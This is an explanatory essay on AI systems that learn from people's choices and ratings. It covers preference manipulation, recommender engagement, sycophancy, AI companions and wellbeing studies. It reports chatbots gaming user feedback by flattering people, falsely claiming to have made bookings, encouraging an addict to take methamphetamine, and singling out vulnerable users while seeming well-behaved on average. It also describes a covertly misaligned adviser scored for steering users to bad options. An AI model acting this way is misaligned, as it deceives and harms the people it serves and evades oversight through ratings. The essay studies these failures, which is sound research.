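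Another of the paper's examples is harder to accept, because the person's preference is unambiguous. They rate inaction above influence in both of their possible states of mind, by 5 to 0 in A and by 25 to 20 in B. Influence puts the person in B, and inaction returns them to A. Over five steps starting from A, constant inaction earns 25, while influencing the person four times and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The system gains by keeping the person in B, where they rate both options higher. A hedonist might approve if the higher ratings meant more pleasure. A desire theorist would find it harder to approve, because the person never wants the influence, before or after it.

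### Holding people to what they first wanted

A developer could instead score every step by the person's initial state of mind, θ₀:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

If Bob starts with his original outlook, the best policy for a system with this objective is to do nothing, since his later wants don't affect its score.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories for as long as it runs. If he somehow returned to his original outlook, the system would push him back towards conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them. Updating the system regularly may not help,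 because a person it has kept in one state of mind will probably express the same preferences again.

A system that optimises initial reward can also change the person it is supposed to be faithful to. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet. The best policy according to his initial ambition is to turn him into a poet and keep him one, although from then on he would score his life at −10 a step. Those scores would total −500 after fifty steps, but they don't count towards initial reward.

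Ignoring changes in people's wants doesn't prevent them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns what people like. But the more it sticks to recommendations that have already done well, instead of trying others, the more it can polarise its users. This result comes from a mathematical model and depends on the assumption that tastes move towards recommendations.

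### Eight objectives and how each one fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, two of which are their own proposals.

| Objective | What the system aims for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when the person's current state of mind scores each step | Converts Bob, because later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The highest total when the person's state of mind at the end scores every step | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving of, and converts Bob even if there is only one step |
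| Initial reward | The highest total when the person's state of mind at the start scores every step | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total when the scores come from the states of mind the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Gives up on helping people to develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and still makes Derek a poet |
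| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward that leaves the person's states of mind evolving as they would have without the system | Blocks welcome changes too, and often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the next step alone, by the person's current state of mind | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The highest total by one state of mind that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose it, and can still change the person into someone who rejects it |
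| ParetoUD | A policy that no reachable state of mind rates below inaction, and that cannot be improved for one without making it worse for another | Often leaves inaction as the only option, as with Bob |

Some of these resemble methods already in use. When a person rates a chatbot's answer after reading it, the answer has already influenced the state of mind in which they judge it. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken the usual training on human ratings to final reward, which encourages a system to win the rater over by flattery or by hiding information. The comparison is loose, since one could also treat each answer as a single step and call the method myopic. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, but it privileges a state of mind that no real person could reach.

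Final reward has an odd result in Derek's case. The best policy is to push him to write poetry until the last step and then stop. He then stops being a poet and admires poets again, and final reward evaluates his years of poetry by the preferences he has at that point.

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

V(π; θ) ≥ V(doing nothing; θ) for every θ the person could reach.

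This rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would then think it the best choice. But the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The rule was inspired by the economist's idea of a deal that leaves nobody worse off. It also extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul had required only that people judge themselves better off afterwards, but a nudge might well pass that test by manipulating people's preferences.

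Considering the preferences a person would have in every possible state of mind protects Bob, since he would object to each conspiracy theory with his original outlook. But it also allows preferences that only manipulation could produce to block a recommendation. If a system could turn someone into a fanatic who resented all healthy food, the fanatic's objection would count against recommending a salad, even if the system never manipulated the person that way.

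### Planning further ahead, or less far

Developers also choose how many steps ahead a system plans, which engineers call its horizon. A short horizon rules out some forms of influence. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's politics, a system that plans only three conversations ahead won't discover how to do it.

A short horizon can also make influence suboptimal, as it does for Bob when the system plans only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward in models with two states of mind, no randomness and irreversible influence. If the best average reward per step is higher after influence than without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. The initial loss of reward is fixed, so its effect on the average shrinks as the number of steps grows.

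Clickbait gets more engagement at first but makes people lose trust in what the system recommends. A recommender that plans one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead can learn that it lowers engagement over time. YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Longer horizons might also let a system find strategies that work only over months, such as encouraging habits that are hard to break.

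The effect can reverse twice. In one artificial example, influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Leaving the person alone gains 1 a step. After five steps, influence has a total of 4 and inaction 5. After six, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead until the sixteenth step, when its total is 15 and inaction's is 16. So influence is optimal for a system that plans between six and fifteen steps ahead, but not for one that plans fewer or more.

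It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but based each choice on a prediction of how long the whole viewing session would last. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of the system's choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will approach the policy that long-range planning would have found.

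### Penalising change that would not have happened anyway

A developer could penalise a system for shifting people's preferences away from how they would otherwise have changed, instead of limiting how far ahead it plans. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They could not have checked the method on real users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences.

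The researchers represented each user's taste as an angle on a circle, and items closer to that angle engaged the user more. Users picked items with some randomness, and their tastes could then shift towards ones they expected the system to satisfy more easily. All users started with tastes near 130°. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes were around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

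A neural network then learned from 7,500 ten-step histories to estimate how users' tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed. It received only the items on offer and the users' picks, which a real company would also have.

The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three engagement scores, based on the person's current taste, their initial taste, and the taste they would have had by then under a recommender that offered items at random. The researchers treated change under random recommendations as an approximation to natural change. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users.

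| | By current taste | By initial taste | By "natural" taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Many steps ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned many steps ahead got the most engagement by moving people towards one part of the circle. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to where they had begun. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this mostly shows that training worked, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The drop in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, is more informative because it suggests how much engagement a company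 might have to give up.

The penalty also worked when the recommender trained only on the neural network's imitation of the users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 when judged by the simulated users' true tastes, against 3.36 without the penalty. The network's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was too high, at 7.17, but its estimates still ranked the two correctly.

The researchers built in the incentive to manipulate the simulated users, and real users may not change in the same way. Using a random feed as the baseline is also a problem, because the simulated users' tastes drifted under it too. If most posts on a platform are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry as well, and the penalty would treat the resulting change in taste as safe.

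### Asking people how they want to change

A penalty on unnatural change also discourages change that people want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that a recommender may cause a shift that the user welcomes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he misses out on so much good food. He would benefit from a system that slowly gave him a taste for them. Someone with a guilty pleasure, by contrast, enjoys a certain kind of film but wishes they didn't. Two people might click on the same film, and only their meta-preferences (their preferences about what they like) would show that one of them would be glad to lose the taste for it.

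Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item is likely to change users and get their permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn people what to expect. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could explain that this was a passing whim. People also care how their preferences change. Someone who hopes to enjoy opera may want to develop that taste by listening to it, rather than through manipulation.

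This requires the system to predict its effect on each person accurately, which is difficult. It also relies on meta-preferences being more stable than ordinary wants. Ashton and Franklin think they usually are, since walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But they accept that a recommender could circumvent this approach by changing the meta-preferences first, as Zinke described.

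Asking people what they prefer can influence their answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. A system that asks for permission also chooses the wording, so its developer would have to make sure that the system gained nothing from getting a yes.

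### A change of mind, or a slip

Before deciding which of a person's preferences to serve, an AI system needs to know whether those preferences have changed. Someone who gives two different answers may have reconsidered, or may have been tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell these cases apart in moral decisions. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney, given eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life the transplant would add, and how much they used to drink.

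The study covered 404 people who completed between three and five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Someone who finished all five sessions judged each of those six pairs of patients ten times. If they chose one patient eight times and the other twice, they departed from their usual answer 20% of the time.

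On average, people departed from their usual answer in about 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less so when some favoured each patient. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. The further apart two sessions were, the less similar their models were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

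About 150 people gave steady answers that fitted much the same model throughout, and about 150 others were unsteady in both respects. Many of the steady people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. An AI system should follow their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier ones if they had grown tired and taken a short cut. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which had happened from the choices alone, and they conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

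The difference also matters for prediction. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for those who were steady in both. For the unsteady group, errors also tended to increase as time passed after training. The choices were hypothetical, and two weeks is a short time for a moral outlook to develop, so much of the instability may have been noise. The choices were also about who deserves a kidney, so they are weak evidence of what is good for the person choosing. But the same difficulty arises when Alice asks for fast food. She may have decided that her diet was making her miserable, or she may just be hungry.

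### When two people's numbers are the same

Even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences would not show which of them to serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, Diana rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's case has exactly the same ratings, and the system's actions have the same effects in both cases.

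Many people who think it is wrong to convert Bob would find it acceptable to nudge Diana. If they are correct, a rule that uses only the scores and how actions change them cannot give the right answer in both cases, because it must treat the two alike. Someone could argue that the cases are alike, perhaps because nudging Diana against her present wishes is also paternalistic. If they are not, the difference has to come from something outside the model.

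One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the new preferences rest on true beliefs. Bob's new outlook presumably rests on false ones, whereas Diana's rests on having exercised and felt better. The model loses this difference because θ combines beliefs with preferences, but a developer could recover it by asking what Bob would want if he knew the facts. Another way is to consider meta-preferences, since Diana may be glad, on a calm day, that a trainer can get her off the sofa. Kanwal and Tran combine several such standards. They want AI systems to keep the development of people's preferences "coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded", empowering and protected from manipulation. Diana's nudge might meet all of these standards, but Bob's conversion would fail several.

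Derek's case is harder. Neither he nor the poet he would become is mistaken about poetry. Derek endorses his ambition and accepts that it may not make him happy, but the poet would wish he had never started. A hedonist would advise the assistant to leave Derek alone. Someone who counts only global desires might tell it to encourage him, as they would tell Plant's struggling artist to go on painting. The developer has to take a side in that dispute, or let Derek take one, before the assistant can choose.

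Leaving the decision to the user works better for some conflicts than for others. Alice could tell her assistant at the outset to ignore any request for fast food made within an hour of a mealtime, but to accept a change of plan if she still wanted it the next morning. That would deal with hunger and still allow for a real change of mind. But the Alice who wants to be healthy sets this rule, and a later Alice may reject it along with the diet.

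## Whether systems trained on choices and ratings leave people better off

Alice's assistant raised its score by changing what she wanted. A system can also fail people whose wants stay the same, if what they click on or rate highly isn't good for them. Researchers have looked for this in social media feeds, chatbots and AI companions. Some studies assigned people to different systems at random, which helps show what caused any difference in outcomes. Others compared people who had chosen for themselves what to use. Some of the studies' measures suit one theory of wellbeing better than another.

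### The host and the bowl of crisps

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social media platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

One mathematical model divides each user into two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

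While the reflective self is still interested, each post is worth v̄ to it on average. Looking at a post takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Each post grabs the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

The reflective self's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, each with a net benefit of v̄ − W. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, gaining nothing from them and losing W each time. The expected number of posts in a visit, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are therefore

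E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v̄ is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
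| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The company can observe how many posts people view but not how much good the posts do them. Its figures improve steadily until the user suddenly quits. If the company had made its posts interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 and leaving p at 0, the user would also have viewed ten posts, but with a net benefit of 10 rather than none.

Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so making posts more moreish doesn't always leave people worse off. If enjoyment on reflection rises with moreishness, p, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, the user does best when p is 0.5, viewing six posts for a benefit of 6. But engagement peaks when p is about 0.9, and the user then views between thirteen and fourteen posts for no net benefit.

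Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to benefit its users. The company still goes wrong because it treats engagement as a measure of benefit, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to solve the problem. However, in the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the person's real ones. A hedonist might also count the pleasure the impulsive self gets from each crisp, and Infante and colleagues would doubt that everyone has a consistent reflective self to consult. We also can't tell from the model how often real feeds resemble crisps.

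### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study that asked 806 American Twitter users about the posts an algorithm picked for them. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it and how it made them feel.

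On average, people rated the tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically spread around their average, so this is a very small difference.) They rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking, so it would have been a clear success if time spent measured welfare. But judged by what people said they wanted, the ranking barely improved the tweets they saw overall and made the political ones worse.

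Across all topics, Twitter's engagement-based ranking did slightly better than a simple list of recent tweets, so clicks and replies carried some information about what people wanted. Engagement did worse in the news study, where a feed built to maximise it matched young adults' stated wishes less well than chance.

The findings about emotions are harder to interpret. The posts chosen by the engagement ranking left readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and more anxious and sad, but also happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. To judge whether readers were better off, a hedonist would need to know how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger, and whether either feeling lasted after people closed the app.

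Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and made people happier. But it achieved this mostly by leaving out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the opponents stayed about the same. Someone who thinks it is good for people to understand their opponents would not count the new feed as a clear improvement.

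Because everyone rated both sets of tweets, differences between people can't explain these results. But the researchers didn't assign people to use one feed or the other for weeks, so they couldn't test whether either feed made people's lives go better. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling past them.

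### How approval teaches a chatbot to flatter

Chatbots learn more from ratings than from clicks. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that ratings are no safer, even though giving one takes a moment's thought. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

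The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that had each looked helpful alone. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and their responses suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Comparing users of the new version with users of the old one is a good way to find out whether a change increases approval, just as Twitter's experiments were a good way to find out whether a ranking lengthens visits. But neither kind of trial can show whether approval or time spent is a good measure of how well people are doing.

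Suppose users are right 70% of the time, and give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agree with them but only 50% of answers that correct them. A chatbot that always agrees will get a thumbs-up 80% of the time. One that agrees when users are right and corrects them when they are wrong will get 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. Training on these ratings favours the chatbot that always agrees, even though users didn't ask for flattery and engineers didn't intend it. Kazeev and Phan regard sycophancy as the strongest evidence that preference data is a poor target for training competence. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's own views.

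A chatbot can also learn to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win good feedback from users simulated by other language models. Some learned to claim they had made bookings when they hadn't. One acting as a therapist encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, chatbots learned to pick them out and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

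This kind of targeting is easy to miss in average ratings. Suppose all users would rate a good answer 7 out of 10, but two in every hundred would rate a harmful answer 10. A chatbot that gives the harmful answer only to those two raises its average rating from 7 to 7.06. Williams and colleagues added safety training and used another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. The users were simulated and the settings rewarded manipulation, so the experiments show that training on feedback can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

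In a study of 438 people, Hall and Hart (2026) found that participants liked an agreeable chatbot more but reported learning more from one that challenged them. This is direct evidence that people can prefer one chatbot even when they think another helps them more in some way. But the participants were judging their own learning, and people can enjoy a conversation for good reasons unrelated to learning.

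Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot might take over a person's judgement, such as when a user sends a confrontational message exactly as Claude drafted it and may later regret it. The potential for severe harm of this kind appeared in only about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. But users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably, so training on their approval might encourage more of them.

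Learning from people need not make a system sycophantic, however. After Anthropic added examples of good personal guidance to the training of Opus 4.7, the model was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. The improvement carried over to other subjects. To do this, Anthropic had to decide what good guidance looked like rather than simply follow users' ratings.

### Liking a companion and wanting it

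AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Their effect on welfare is hard to judge from behaviour, because people may return to a companion every day out of enjoyment, need or habit. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to separate these reasons in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

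In randomised trials with 3,532 people, the researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it sought a relationship with the user more strongly for some people than for others. People found the relationship-seeking versions appealing at first. This appeal declined over time, but signs of attachment grew and people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, the researchers found no clear benefit to people's psychological or social health.

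People grew more attached to the companion while enjoying it less, as one would expect if people can want something more while liking it less, which Berridge argues happens in addiction. A company that counted return visits would record a success. On Heathwood's version of desire theory, whether people were better off depends on whether they still enjoyed the companion when they got what they wanted. They still liked it, though less than before, so some of their wanting could still have been genuine attraction. For a hedonist, the falling enjoyment matters more than the growing attachment, unless being without the companion also became painful.

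OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a controlled study that assigned some people to talk to ChatGPT by voice and others by text. Using voice was associated with better emotional wellbeing when people used it briefly, but worse wellbeing when they used it for long periods every day. Participants largely chose how long to talk, so some of the heaviest users may have talked for so long because they were already unhappy.

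### Confiding in an AI companion

The same difficulty affects the best-known study of companions, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The researchers, at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of these users donated.

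Their measure of wellbeing combined six survey questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. It therefore includes things that matter to hedonists, to those who ask people to judge their own lives, and to those who put relationships on a list of goods. The man who has never wanted friends would score lower for lacking social support even if he didn't mind, so anyone using the measure partly assumes that companionship with people is good for everyone.

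Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, which may be closer to writing a story with a partner than to having a friend. Still, the results suggest that people's stated reasons for using a product can leave out much of what they do with it.

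Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their analysis with three ways of identifying companionship. In the table, a negative number means companionship went with lower wellbeing, or that its link with lower wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more. An asterisk marks results that could easily have arisen by chance.

| How the researchers identified companionship | Link with wellbeing | Change in the link with more intense use | Change in the link with more confiding |
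|---|---|---|---|
| The person's stated main purpose | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| The person's description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01* | −0.11* |
| The subjects of donated chats | −0.27 | −0.13* | Not estimated |

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing on all three measures. The finding about confiding is less certain. When the researchers grouped people by their stated main purpose, greater willingness to confide was associated with slightly higher wellbeing (0.08) among those who used chatbots mainly for other things, but lower wellbeing (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30) among those who used them mainly for companionship. This contrast depends on about 133 people, and it was much smaller when the researchers instead grouped people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

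More intense use of chatbots in general was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey data (0.27), but not in the donated chats. A company that measured only how much people used its product might therefore conclude that it was doing them good, and overlook the people who used it for companionship.

Low wellbeing may lead people to confide in companion chatbots, so these findings don't show that the chatbots make people unhappy. People with fewer close friends were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and to confide in them, and people with fewer friends tend to be less happy anyway. Emotional distress was a common topic in the donated chats of those who confided most, and some wrote about suicidal thoughts. If low wellbeing is why they confided, a person could be better off for having the chatbot and still score lower on wellbeing than someone who didn't need one.

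Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that chatbot companions make up for a lack of friends. If they did, having few friends should have been linked to a smaller loss of wellbeing among people who used chatbots for company than among others, but the researchers found no such difference. This counts against companions being a good substitute for friends, but because the study didn't use random assignment, it can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbots.

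Following people over time helps to show whether chatbot use or low wellbeing came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users twice, reports that neither intense use (−0.01) nor confiding (−0.03) at the first survey predicted lower wellbeing at the second, after adjusting for initial wellbeing. Both figures are close enough to zero to be chance. Initial wellbeing was a much better predictor (0.73). The paper links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing indirectly, through less contact with other people. Reduced contact may be how the harm happens, but a survey can't rule out that something else, such as depression, made people both withdraw from others and keep talking to a chatbot.

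### How people use AI, and how much

Most people don't use chatbots mainly for company. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) studied about 2,000 people who used Claude for many different purposes. Their wellbeing was generally more strongly related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use. People rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew their own minds. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the full report, time spent on the Claude website, days of use and number of conversations were almost unrelated to all four ratings. Even the heaviest users did not rate themselves significantly lower, though there were few of them. Among people who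 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, heavier users reported slightly higher life satisfaction, but higher incomes could explain both their heavier use and their satisfaction.

People's ratings had more to do with what Anthropic calls intentionality, which means using AI by deliberate choice and feeling in control of it. In March, 86% said their use was a considered choice, while 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need. People with higher intentionality scores gave higher ratings on all four measures, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for feeling capable and 0.17 for life satisfaction (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

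This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model well. If one person's hour with Claude is deliberate and another's is mostly habit, the two hours will look alike in the company's records but may do very different amounts of good. Averaging over both kinds of user could then hide any relation between time and wellbeing. But the finding would also be consistent with Claude making no difference to anyone's wellbeing, if people who run their lives deliberately also use AI deliberately.

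The correlations are also fairly weak. The shared variation, found by squaring the correlation, is about 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction. Some people give high ratings to everything, and when Anthropic allowed for this, the links with life satisfaction and feeling capable weakened. The link with self-knowledge may be stronger partly because the questions overlap. Someone who reports making considered choices about AI is likely to also report relying on their own judgement.

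People who felt that AI extended their abilities also tended to report slightly higher wellbeing, while those who used it reluctantly because they saw no alternative tended to report lower wellbeing. A programmer who misses writing code by hand but thinks there is no going back may use Claude as much as an enthusiast does, so their usage records would not show that only the enthusiast was getting what they wanted.

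Over the six months, the only overall measure that changed significantly was how capable people felt, which fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. It fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, and a quarter of that age group said at least one of their skills had got worse. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the decline. Many young people start a course or a new job in September, and the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it can't show whether young people in general felt less capable that autumn.

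Anthropic has an obvious interest in finding that heavy use does no harm. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, criticised the company for writing its own questions when it could easily have used established psychological scales. Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and people who had become unhappy with AI may have been less likely to reply. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, also noted the conflict of interest but said the results matched his own observations. The report does include findings awkward for Anthropic. According to Huxiu, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's in the spring contained clearly sycophantic replies. Part of that gap arose because women and men talked about different things, and by September the rates had fallen to 1%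 and 0.5%.

Changing how much people use AI is a better way to test whether the amount of use matters. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The researchers are from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, and several also worked on the Character.AI study. Of the participants, 84.4% said productivity was their most frequent use of AI.

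Giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely (−0.10) than giving it up for a day. Many had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Two weeks after they went back to using it, the difference was somewhat larger (−0.16). This increase is odd because they were using AI again, although they might have kept up new habits or friendships. Both estimates are small, and the first is only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). Participants also knew whether they were using AI, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

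Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Heavy AI users may differ from light users in ways that cancel out a small effect on loneliness, so a comparison between them could miss it. Loneliness is also only part of wellbeing. Someone who felt less lonely for a fortnight might have fallen behind at work in that time or spent their evenings on tedious paperwork.

The participants went back to using AI after the trial. An economist who relied on revealed preference would take this as evidence that they were better off with it. They may have thought the time it saved was worth a little loneliness, and on a desire theory they could be right. But they may not have noticed that they were less lonely without it, or may have gone back out of habit. The researchers could have told them how their loneliness scores had changed and then asked whether they wanted to go back. Their answers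 would have been better evidence of what they wanted than their return to AI.

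## Whether AI is changing what people want

The ChatGPT users who went back to AI after two weeks without it may have wanted it for the same reasons as before, or long use may have changed what they wanted, for instance by making them less willing to work through a decision alone. Evidence about this is hard to interpret because it covers three kinds of change: in what people believe about their options, in what they choose, and in what they want once the system is gone.

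Suppose Priya wants a cheap fitness tracker that counts steps accurately. If an AI adviser falsely tells her that only an expensive model is accurate, she may buy it, but she still wants the same things and is mistaken about how to get them. If a shopping agent orders the expensive model and she doesn't bother to return it, only the choice has changed. If the tracker's app gets her interested in her sleep scores and she still cares about them a year after deleting the app, her wants have changed.

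Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps to produce it, and that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. Priya might come to like the expensive tracker because she has worn it for months, but a record of her purchase is not evidence that this has happened.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

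*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden aim could steer people towards bad options. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

The researchers gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. Others chose how to deal with a personal problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse products included one that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The worse ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

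Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One chatbot tried to help. Another had a hidden aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on the published paper, describes this aim as a score: 100 points for getting the user to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and 0 for the best. A third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

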